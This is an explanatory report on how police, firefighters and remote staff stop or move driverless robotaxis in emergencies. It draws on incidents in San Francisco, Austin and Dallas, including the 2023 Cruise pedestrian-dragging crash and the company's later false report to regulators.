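# Emergency takeover of driverless cars: when police, firefighters and others may stop or move an automated vehicle

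## What it means for police or firefighters to take over a driverless car

A driverless car has no human driver in it. Software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Engineers call any vehicle with such software an automated vehicle, even if a person sits at the wheel. Driverless cars that carry paying passengers are called robotaxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 3,000 robotaxis in service in March 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). General Motors' Cruise, an early rival, left the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have since entered it.

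Across four cities, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes of the kind people normally report to police, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Police and fire departments are mostly troubled by other problems, such as a car that stops across the door of a fire station or on top of a hose, with no driver whom a firefighter can tell to move.

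Takeover means that an authorised person other than the occupant stops a driverless car, moves it, or directs where it goes. That person may be a police officer, firefighter, paramedic or emergency dispatcher acting in that role, a regulator, or a member of the car company's remote staff. This report calls the first four "emergency officials", though statutes define the group in different ways. The phrase "emergency-vehicle takeover" can mislead, because people take control of the car, not fire engines or ambulances.

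### How the software drives, and why it stops

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of public incidents and possible remedies, describes the usual driverless-car software as a chain of four stages. Perception software uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify the objects around the car. Prediction software estimates where each object will go. Planning software computes a path that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law, and control software turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer designs combine several stages in one trained network.

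Suppose a firefighter drags a hose across the street. A driverless car's perception software may label a person and perhaps a low, flat object. Its prediction software estimates that the person will reach the kerb in two seconds, and its planning software finds a path over the hose that hits nobody and breaks no rule. None of these steps requires the information that a building is on fire and the hose is supplying water to fight it.

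The software also estimates how reliable its own detections, forecasts and plans are. When it can no longer drive safely within the conditions its makers designed it for, it falls back to a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the vocabulary standard of the engineering society SAE International. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) paraphrases the standard's definition as a condition to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be completed". In practice the car slows, pulls over if it can, stops and switches on its hazard lights. A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society calls the term ambiguous and notes that it covers both where the vehicle stops and what it does once stopped.

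Not moving is a sound default because a driverless car, unlike a car with a human at the wheel, can't hand a hard situation back to a driver. It must either act on a picture of the road that its software has reason to distrust or stay still, which keeps it from running into anything.

But the rule assumes that everyone else can work around a stationary car, and Tandon and colleagues identify this assumption as the problem. Their evidence is thin. It covers eleven incidents, one of them involving a delivery robot, and they inferred the causes from news reports and public hearings, not company logs. Still, the rule does make this assumption, which is wrong whenever the stopped car is in a spot that someone else needs.

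The rule also helps only if the software detects that it cannot handle a situation. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) consider this harder than stopping the car. If the training data include too few people in yellow clothes, they write, the software might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person, and it might treat emergency tape as harmless plastic. Something like that seems to have happened in San Francisco on 21 March 2023, when two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, caught fallen transit wires on their roofs and kept climbing the hill until the tension in the wire stopped them. Officials therefore need to be able to stop a moving car as well as move one that has stopped.

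### Four forms of takeover

Officials have four ways of doing this, and each depends on different equipment and different people.

| Form | Who gives the order | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Signals and spoken orders | An official or traffic controller near the car | Sensors that pick up the order, and software that ranks it above the ordinary rules of the road |
| Manual override: controls in the car that let a person disable or drive it | An official who can reach the car | A way in, working controls, training, and someone to spare |
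| Stopping or moving the car through remote staff | An official, by phone or intercom; company staff carry it out | Staff who answer, a working network, and a car that can act on their input |
| Orders for an area or a whole fleet | A dispatcher, emergency department or regulator | Legal power or the company's consent, a data link, and cars with somewhere to go |

The first is what officials already use with human drivers, but it failed with a driverless car in 2023. On 22 January, a Cruise car kept advancing on San Francisco firefighters and their hoses. Mission Local (2023) found in fire department reports that one firefighter yelled at the car twice, banged on its hood and smashed a window to make it stop. The technology has improved since. Tandon and colleagues cite a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, and an independent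 review which found that certain robotaxis now respond to traffic police. But the 97% comes from controlled conditions and a fixed set of gestures, and nobody has shown how well the network works when smoke or a parked truck obscures the controller. Systems that follow spoken instructions mostly assume that the instructions are valid and clear, which they may not be at a fire.

Manual override lets an emergency worker move a driverless car without relying on its software to understand the situation. The feature is recent. When a Waymo blocked a fire truck that was backing into its station on 9 May 2023, the company's attendant told a firefighter that he had no way to move the car, and the attendant could not move it either. By March 2026 an Austin police officer could get into a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance and drive it off within a minute and a half of arriving, the Texas Tribune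 reported. Moving the cars takes up officers' time, however. The head of San Francisco's emergency department complained that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked for the feature and that it does not want manual override to be the default.

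In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives the car information or advice while its software keeps driving. In remote driving, a person at a distance steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. The British standards body BSI (2023) expressly excludes driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. After questioning seven American companies, Senator Markey's office (2026) concluded that their remote staff generally guide the car or approve its actions and do not drive it. An official who calls the company is therefore usually asking someone to advise the car's software, and if the software cannot act on the advice, the car stays where it is. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for its 3,000 cars, roughly one for every 43. That may be enough if cars seldom need help, but all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often theirs do.

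An emergency geofencing message is an official's order to keep driverless cars out of a named area or remove them from it. By October 2023, for example, San Francisco's emergency department was sending the companies the location of each active firefighting scene and a distance to keep away from it, according to a presentation by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2023). SFCTA thought it too early to judge whether the companies' changes had helped. A regulator may also have the power to take a whole fleet off the road, though who holds this power varies. Texas cities may not regulate automated vehicles, as City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* explains, but since 2025 state law has let the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles suspend or revoke a company's authorisation.

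### How often cars get in the way

The first substantial count came from San Francisco, where the fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its crews or equipment by 8 August 2023. Most dated from May or later, when Cruise and Waymo were expanding their operations. The total later reached 74. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) reports almost 600 unexpected stops of all kinds since driverless service began. The city considered this a fraction of the true number because the companies did not disclose their own counts.

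The 74 reports are few compared with the department's workload, since a single San Francisco engine answers about 9,100 calls a year, but they are not spread evenly. The most in one day was four, on 21 March 2023, when windstorms felled a record number of trees and the emergency services were already very busy. Koopman and Widen add that 11 of the 74 came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the heaviest demand for emergency crews in the country.

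Austin has the longer record. City staff logged 73 complaints between July 2023 and December 2024, 31 of them from fire and police officials, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). By March 2026 the log had 230 complaints. The rate rose from about four a month in the earlier period to about ten a month afterwards, even though Cruise, the subject of 53 of the early incidents, had left. The log includes collisions and near misses as well as obstructed traffic and ignored police directions. The city does not validate the reports, and the log omits incidents that people post only on social media. The counts are also not adjusted for the growth of the fleets, so they don't show whether the average car has become better or worse. In July 2026 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, nonetheless judged the interference a clear enough pattern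 to issue a public call to the industry.

### The case for takeover and the doubts about it

On 14 July 2023 a Cruise car stood in front of a burning, fully occupied apartment building at Post and Larkin streets. It blocked both places where the fire truck could have raised its ladder, and it did not move while the crew waited 30 seconds. The car may have been doing well by its software's measures, since it was not touching anything and no collision was imminent. But the firefighters knew that the truck needed that space for its ladder because the building was burning with people inside. The main argument for takeover is that emergency crews can know why a car needs to move when its software does not. The other is that police officers already overrule traffic lights and direct drivers into the wrong lane, and the same authority should apply to driverless cars.

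Police and firefighters might need to take over less often if the software got better at yielding unprompted. Waymo says it prefers its cars to clear the lane on their own when they can. Koopman and Widen suggest making yielding a fixed constraint. For example, the car would leave the travel lane whenever a fire truck with its siren on is near, regardless of the software's estimate of the collision risk. Rules like that would cover the common cases, but human orders would still be useful in cases that rule writers are unlikely to foresee, such as a crew needing room to place a ladder.

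An order to move the car may not arrive in time. In the San Francisco reports from June 2023, moving a car that blocked a fire station took more than two minutes in one case and more than eight in another, with company staff on the line both times. During a power cut in December 2025, one emergency worker waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The harm caused by such delays is disputed. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* reports that a fire department memo blamed two stalled Cruise cars after a pedestrian died in August 2023. In 2024, Koopman and Widen found no incident that anyone had definitively shown to have harmed a person.

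People also give wrong orders. In January 2026, a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus in Austin because a remote agent had told it that it could, according to a preliminary finding by federal crash investigators. Two authorities can also disagree. In July 2023, a San Francisco firefighter put a traffic cone on the hood of a Cruise car that had come dangerously close to his truck. The company's representative asked for the cone to be removed so that staff could move the car remotely. The firefighter refused until somebody came in person.

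Takeover powers can also be abused. A car that obeys a raised hand may obey anyone in a reflective jacket, and a remote channel for moving cars is a target for people who want to move many of them. Tandon and colleagues want the software to estimate both what an order means and whether its source is legitimate. That seems right, but every check that keeps out impostors also delays real firefighters, who may have thirty seconds to act.

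### When a protective choice turns irrational

Most of the cars in these incidents, or the companies running them, were making protective choices, meaning actions taken to keep the occupants safe. The cars were not malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. A protective choice has an irrational outcome when its purpose cannot justify the result, either because it causes more harm than it avoids or because it puts the occupants in more danger. This can happen in four ways.

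One is harm to others far out of proportion to the risk avoided. The car at Post and Larkin is an example, if it had stopped out of caution, because a slightly lower chance of a low-speed scrape did not justify obstructing a ladder.

A stopped driverless car can also put its occupant in more danger. On 5 August 2023 a Waymo parked between a fire engine and a burning car, and firefighters had to carry a charged hose around it. Anyone riding in it would have been sitting beside the fire. A stop can look alarming without adding danger, however. A video from Austin showed a Waymo halted near railway tracks as a train approached, but the company says the car made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres short of them, according to CBS News' *Waymo launches pothole data-sharing program in Austin*. If so, the stop was ordinary caution. Waymo still restricted travel through similar crossings while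 it reviewed the matter.

A tiny change in what the car perceives can also change its choice. For example, software might brake whenever its confidence that the lane is clear drops below 0.90. The car would then keep driving at 0.91 but stop at 0.89, a difference that a passing shadow could cause. Any rule with a threshold has a point where this happens, and it usually does little harm. It becomes irrational when the two actions have very different consequences and the small change in confidence is almost no evidence of which is safer, as when the car stops in front of an ambulance. In a real crash somewhat like this, a robotaxi following a long articulated bus detected both halves, tracked the front one, disregarded the rear one and ran into it.

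Finally, choices that are sensible one by one can be harmful together. In August 2023 ten Cruise cars halted at the same San Francisco junction and blocked two one-way streets. Cruise told the Christian Science Monitor (*A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future*) that festival crowds had filled the phone network, which delayed the remote staff who might have moved the cars. The chances of each car stopping are not independent, because the cars share their software, the phone network and the traffic lights. A single fault can stop them all, and every one of them then needs the same few remote staff. If each of ten cars instead had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping in a given hour, the probability of all ten stopping in the same hour would be 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. As a modest remedy, Koopman and Widen propose that a robotaxi should keep off any street where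 another has just got stuck.

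## San Francisco, October 2023: a safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside ran over a woman in central San Francisco after a human driver hit her and knocked her into its lane. The human driver fled. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath, because its software was designed to pull over after the kind of collision it had recorded. She survived with severe injuries.

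The fullest account is a January 2024 report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a state regulator. It includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither firm was disinterested. Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (Smith, 2024), and Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers interviewed no regulators, and much of the description of the software is blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged Quinn Emanuel's timeline with Exponent's and drew far more critical conclusions, but he used the same data, so his account does not independently confirm theirs.

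### From the green light to the last stop

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the kerbside lane. After the light turned green, the woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and carried her forward on its hood and roof before she fell to the right.

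| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
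| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | rising to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car | moving |
| 5.8 | A wheel fault triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing in front of it. Its prediction software had correctly forecast that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path, so it did not account for this.

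Whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane, so braking in response to her fall would have come slightly too late. The Nissan's collision happened 2.1 seconds before she landed, which left more time to brake. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the robotaxi's collision "may not have been avoidable" even if it had braked in response to the Nissan's, which is hard to square with its own figure. Its argument about human drivers is stronger, because they take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than another second to stop, and a driver in the robotaxi's place would have had 2.9 seconds in all.

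### Why pulling over counted as safe

After a collision, Cruise's software could either stop the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this crash, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side impact, which it ranked as less severe, so the car pulled over.

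The software located an impact by looking up where the struck object had been just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors, leaving only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in their view. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

The car moved because of a second error as well. It had already stopped in the outermost lane, with only a bicycle lane to its right, which was where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled on the car's digital map, so the software rejected the spot. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been correct.

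When choosing how to respond to a collision, the car's software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. It had lost track of the woman, but it had still registered an impact with something in this category. Exponent therefore rejects the explanation that the car moved because its software did not recognise a person.

Pulling over reduces the risk that a car stopped in a live lane may be hit from behind. There had been months of complaints about stationary Cruise cars, and in August the state had got the company to halve its fleet. Koopman raises the possibility that this criticism pushed the designers towards moving the car quickly. Koopman and Widen, who criticise cars for freezing in front of emergency crews, fault this one for moving before anyone had located the woman. The two objections are compatible, because in both cases the car failed to account for the people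 around it.

The manoeuvre on 2 October was irrational because it offered almost no benefit and the potential harm was very large. The car carried no passengers, it was already in the lane nearest the kerb, and the speed limit was 25 mph. A Cruise contractor at the scene found blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, wrote that the manoeuvre may have caused further injury, and Koopman has no doubt that it did.

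The car stopped dragging the woman because her body resisted its motion and its wheels began turning at different speeds, which the software registered as a mechanical fault. Without that fault, the car might have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet. Her legs were in view of a side camera throughout the drag, but the software never classified or tracked them.

### How much time there was to intervene

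Regulators described the drag as 20 feet at 7 mph. According to the car's data, it lasted seven seconds, rather than the two it would have taken at a steady 7 mph. The car started from rest, peaked at 7.7 mph, lost traction and then slowed gradually, so its average speed was only about 2 mph.

Seven seconds was still too short for the remote staff, contractors in Arizona, to intervene. They had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact, when the manoeuvre was under way. One recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. The other recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". These recollections come from notes a Cruise employee made more than a week later. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after mass layoffs, and neither gave the firm an interview.

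If one of them had had a stop button and pressed it two seconds after connecting, which is quick for an unexpected hazard, the command would have reached the car about seven seconds after the impact, or later if the network was slow. By then the car had been stopping for more than a second because of the wheel fault, so a remote stop would have made little difference. It might have mattered if the car had dragged the woman 100 feet. That would have taken about nine seconds at 7.7 mph, so stopping the car at the seven-second mark could have spared her the last 40 feet or so.

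The staff were probably not meant to intervene in this way. Cruise told the DMV that the car had started the manoeuvre on its own. Remote staff gave input after the final stop, when they confirmed the collision and spoke to the emergency crews.

An order from a police officer or firefighter would have come long after the crash was over. A bystander's call reached emergency dispatchers about two minutes after the crash, and crews were on the scene after eight. California now requires companies to answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds, but the crash lasted less than 12 seconds from the Nissan's impact to the robotaxi's last stop. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 335 metres in 30 seconds. The limit also applies only to answering the phone, after which the official must still explain what is wrong and somebody must act on it.

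After the car had stopped, emergency crews took it over through its remote staff. They spoke to the staff through the car and told them several times to disable it, switch it off and make sure it would not move. This mattered because the woman was still underneath, with a tyre resting on at least one of her legs, and firefighters had to lift the car off her with heavy rescue equipment. The car stayed where it was. The takeover worked because the car was already stationary and the officials could see who was under it.

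Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called the emergency services, although staff had been watching from the first seconds. A call from them might have brought help up to two minutes earlier. The staff instead reported a "minor collision", and Cruise did not raise the incident to its most serious category until 11:31 p.m., two hours after the crash.

### A rule to stay still after hitting a person

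After its first stop, the robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it began dragging the pedestrian. No outsider could have acted in that time, so only software already in the car could have kept it from moving again.

Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath, is unambiguous, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. The evidence supports this, because the staff connected within seconds and had images and sound of the collision, so they would have had good reason to keep the car where it was. Exponent similarly says that a human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on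 without investigating.

The software can also follow the rule without recognising a person under the car. It only has to register that the car has hit something other than a vehicle, which Cruise's software had done. And the rule gives remote staff and emergency officials time to take over.

It would not have prevented the first impact, and a car that hit a rubbish bag would block its lane until someone had looked at the video. With a working connection that might take less than a minute. It could take much longer if the phone network were down, as it was during the festival in August 2023, or if the staff were busy with other cars. That seems acceptable, given that cars should seldom hit anything, but it would add to the obstructions that fire departments already complain about.

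On 2 November Cruise recalled the software, installed in 950 units, and updated the part that detects collisions. Cruise told NHTSA that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The recall filings don't explain how the update works. It may add a general rule about staying still, or it may only correct how the software locates impacts, in which case a different error could still set a car moving.

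Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that, with the old software, a collision that risked serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At Cruise's estimated rate, that distance would produce about 0.6 to 6 such collisions. Waymo's software is different, so the rate may not apply to it, but an event this rare per mile is not negligible once fleets are large.

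Cruise put the update into its supervised test cars but never regained its California permit to run cars without a driver, so there was little chance to see how well the update worked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The agency had counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries.

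### When staying still is the wrong rule

The rule against moving a car with someone underneath can't be absolute. A robotaxi might hit a person on a railway crossing and stop across the tracks with the person underneath as a train approaches. If the car stays, the train may kill the person the rule is supposed to protect. Dragging them a few metres would probably injure them further, but staying would be worse for them. Passengers who can walk could get out, so the person underneath may be the strongest reason to move.

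Cars do stop in or near such places, as the Waymo near the tracks in Austin did. Since April 2026, California has required companies to report whether a car stopped on rail tracks whenever it gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to drive it away or retrieve it.

To use an exception for railway crossings, the software must detect when it applies. The obvious source is the car's map, but a map error is part of the reason the Cruise car moved. To take invented numbers, if one in 1,000 collisions with pedestrians left the car on the rails, and the map wrongly put the car there in one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the cars that used the exception would be dragging someone along an ordinary street. If the software also needed a second sign, such as flashing crossing lights in the camera image, and that sign was wrong only one time in 100, independently of the map, about 1% of the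 moves would be mistaken.

A rail crossing also allows more time for a human decision, because warning lights normally start some time before the train arrives, whereas the Cruise car moved almost at once. Remote staff who connect within five seconds might be able to see the person, the rails and the lights, and could then release the car. One reasonable design would keep the car still until a human released it. The software would move the car by itself only if independent signs confirmed both the rails and the train, and nobody had answered in the time left. On an ordinary street, the car would stay still if remote staff did not answer. This design would still fail in some cases, for instance if smoke hid the lights, but it would let the software move the car by itself only when staying was very likely to be fatal.

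### The video and the permit

Officials who can order a car or a whole fleet to stop need to know what the cars have done. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise staff described the Nissan's part in the crash and relied on a 45-second video to show the rest. A poor internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV maintained that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and found no proof of an intent to mislead. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who saw the video without interruptions, noticed the car's second movement and immediately asked about it.

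Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. The agency fined the company $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted to providing a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

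On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff raised the question of grounding the fleet until they had a fix, but Vogt and his chief operating officer decided against it. The DMV received its copy of the full video only on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the car's behaviour and the omission. Cruise's driverless cars were therefore allowed on California's streets, with the same collision software, for three weeks after the crash.

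## A freeway fire and a mass shooting: police officers drive the car away

The Cruise crash was over before anyone outside the car could have acted, but a driverless car that blocks a road usually stays there for minutes. That gives an officer time to get in and drive it away, if the car has a steering wheel and the company releases the controls. Officers have done this on a closed freeway, near a mass shooting and at an apartment fire, though not all of them knew how.

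### Interstate 280, August 2025

Just before 5 p.m. on 30 August 2025, a car caught fire on Interstate 280 in Woodside, south of San Francisco. The fire spread to the grass, climbed a hillside and jumped the freeway, and the California Highway Patrol closed the road in both directions. Some southbound drivers were stuck between exits. Officers turned them round and escorted them back against the flow of traffic.

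One of the stuck cars was a Waymo with a passenger in the back seat. According to The Almanac, a local newspaper, it first tried to continue south. Another driver filmed it as it pulled out of the queue onto the shoulder and reversed. An officer eventually phoned Waymo, whose staff authorised him to drive the car. He drove it the wrong way off the freeway and left it in a park-and-ride lot, where a tow truck collected it for Waymo.

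Better recognition of police gestures might not have solved this. Driving the wrong way on a freeway is so dangerous that a company has good reason to build software that won't do it, whoever is directing the car. It was safe that afternoon only because the police had closed the road, which the officer knew but the software had no obvious way to check. Remote staff could perhaps have approved the manoeuvre, but they would have been relying on what he told them by phone, whereas letting him drive left the decision with someone who could see the road.

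### One car on Nueces Street

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and wounded 15 near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m., and the first crews arrived within 57 seconds. About eight minutes into the response, a Waymo stopped sideways across Nueces Street, a block and a half from the bar, in front of an ambulance, which took another route.

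FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reported Waymo's explanation. A rider had hailed the car after the shooting, and it met a roadblock near the pick-up point and began a U-turn. Another ambulance appeared when the car was halfway through the turn, and the car "briefly yielded". If that is right, the car blocked the ambulance by stopping to give way to it. Stopping for a siren is sensible at the side of a road, but here the car needed to finish its turn first.

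Early reports differed on how the car got out of the way, but Austin's police later confirmed that an officer drove it manually. In Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), published the day after the shooting, an officer talks to the company through the car's speakers, and after at least a minute "the car drives away" into a parking garage, which reads as if the software or the remote staff had moved it. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes the officer talking to the company and then getting in and driving. Natario (2026), in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, adds that he could be heard from inside the car telling the operator about the active shooter. The conversation was how he got permission to drive. Waymo's statement that a nearby officer "assisted"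 fits either version.

The bystander's video runs for nearly two minutes. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, the officer arrived about 30 seconds in and scanned a code on the side of the car with his phone to reach Waymo. About 30 seconds later he was in the front seat, and he then took nearly a minute to disengage the software and drive to the garage. That agrees with the minute and a half that the Texas Tribune reported. The police said "a few minutes" at a hearing in April, and Waymo said the whole episode took under three, perhaps because both were counting from when the car first stopped.

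Robert Luckritz, who heads the county's ambulance service, said the day after the shooting that he did not believe the blockage had affected any patient's outcome. He cited the 57 seconds and the more than 20 units that responded. The number of units is the better argument, since one diverted ambulance among 20 may well make no difference. The 57 seconds has little relevance because the car got in the way several minutes later.

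### Four or five cars at Sixth and Guadalupe

Austin officials gave a fuller account on 29 April, at a joint meeting of two city council committees. Waymo declined to attend and said it had already briefed the city in private, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Firefighters described a second blockage. Minutes after the first, The Austin Chronicle reported, they had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets and found four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances queuing behind them. For several minutes, while the traffic lights went through several cycles, police and firefighters signalled by hand for the cars to continue south. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote staff.

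This was probably the more serious of the two blockages, because it held up several ambulances for longer. Officials' statements about patients referred to the car on Nueces Street. Without times for each ambulance at Guadalupe, nobody can tell whether the second delay hurt anyone.

It also shows a limit of manual override. At the pace of the Nueces takeover, one officer would need seven and a half minutes to drive away five cars, and would have to get each one released separately. Remote staff may be able to release several at once, so calling them is more useful than driving the cars manually when a group has to be moved.

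Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said his department had noticed since July 2023 that the cars struggled with human traffic control and complied more with traffic lights than with officers. That can't fully explain what happened on Guadalupe, where the lights must have turned green more than once. Crowds may have contributed. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*, people at the meeting also watched a video from the same night of a Waymo that had frozen because of the pedestrians around it.

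Waymo had reason to expect its cars to do better. In 2024 it announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had confirmed in closed-course tests that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Conditions on a closed course are very different from those in a bar district at two in the morning. San Francisco's police have had similar trouble on ordinary duty. An official there told the Police Executive Research Forum, an American research group for police leaders, that Waymos had stopped for motorcycle officers at a junction and then driven round them into a lane cleared for a motorcade. Matthew Holmes, a battalion chief in Austin's fire department, said the department had offered to stage scenes with hoses and hand signals for Waymo to practise on, but that the company had not accepted.

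The cars might never have needed hand signals if they had stayed away from the scene. In a large emergency, Austin alerts the companies and expects them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) away for at least an hour. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, said that the zone on 1 March was "significantly smaller". Council member Paige Ellis told FOX 7 Austin that about half an hour passed between the city's request and the zone taking effect. Waymo replied that it had set up initial zones as soon as the city reported an incident, and had expanded them as the scale became clear. Both accounts could be true if the first zones were small and the full one followed half an hour later. A full-sized zone in force within eight minutes would have covered the spot on Nueces Street. Waymo has since changed its practice to match or exceed the city's request.

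### Dallas, May 2026

On 28 May 2026 a gas explosion and fire at an apartment building in the Oak Cliff district of Dallas killed three people. Jonathan Banda, a county deputy constable, was one of the first two officers to arrive and found an empty Waymo sideways in the street. He told the car to go forward, then reached in and grabbed the steering wheel, but neither worked. He said afterwards that driverless cars were new to him and he had not known how to handle one, according to Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*.

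Banda pressed a button for rider support and waited more than a minute for an answer. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes the call from his body-camera video. He told the assistant about the fire and asked him to move the car at once. "One second", the assistant replied. After more than 30 seconds, the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to move the car himself, and the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number. Banda got the controls about two minutes after he first reached someone, and about three and a half minutes after he first approached the car. The Austin officer had needed less than half as long.

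Waymo says the car was making a three-point turn to leave, as other cars were, and was giving way to passing traffic when Banda approached. It says the street stayed clear and other vehicles passed. But FOX 4's *Dallas County deputy constables honored for bravery after Oak Cliff apartment explosion* reports that the car was blocking a large fire engine. Both accounts could be true, because a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine. Banda remembered that another engine, carrying hoses, was coming down the street as Waymo released the car to him.

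The delay before Banda could move the car probably didn't change the outcome for anyone, but that was luck. He said in FOX 4's *Dallas apartment explosion* that firefighters "couldn't do much" until the gas company had found and closed a shut-off valve.

### The procedure and what slows it

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) explains how officials can take control of the company's Jaguar I-PACE, an electric car with ordinary controls. The official first looks inside for passengers and makes sure that the car will not drive off. Opening any door keeps it in place, because the software won't drive with a door open. If the doors are locked, the official can phone Waymo to unlock them or, when there is no time, break a window. An official needs no permission to hold a stationary car in place, but needs Waymo's to drive it away. The main obstacle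 at this stage is not knowing the procedure. For instance, an official who opens a door to look for the controls also stops the software from moving the car out of the way until somebody shuts the door.

The official then contacts Waymo. Emergency officials can call a 24-hour phone line or scan a code on either front side window to reach it. Pressing any of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel also starts a call with staff in the car. The ordinary remote assistants are supposed to transfer emergency officials to a specialist team, which Axios describes as based in the United States and staffed by Waymo's most experienced agents. Waiting for an answer and being transferred both take time. Banda used rider support and waited more than a minute, while the officer in Austin scanned the code and was in the driver's seat within half a minute. A line reserved for officials ought to be faster,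 but two cases aren't enough to establish that.

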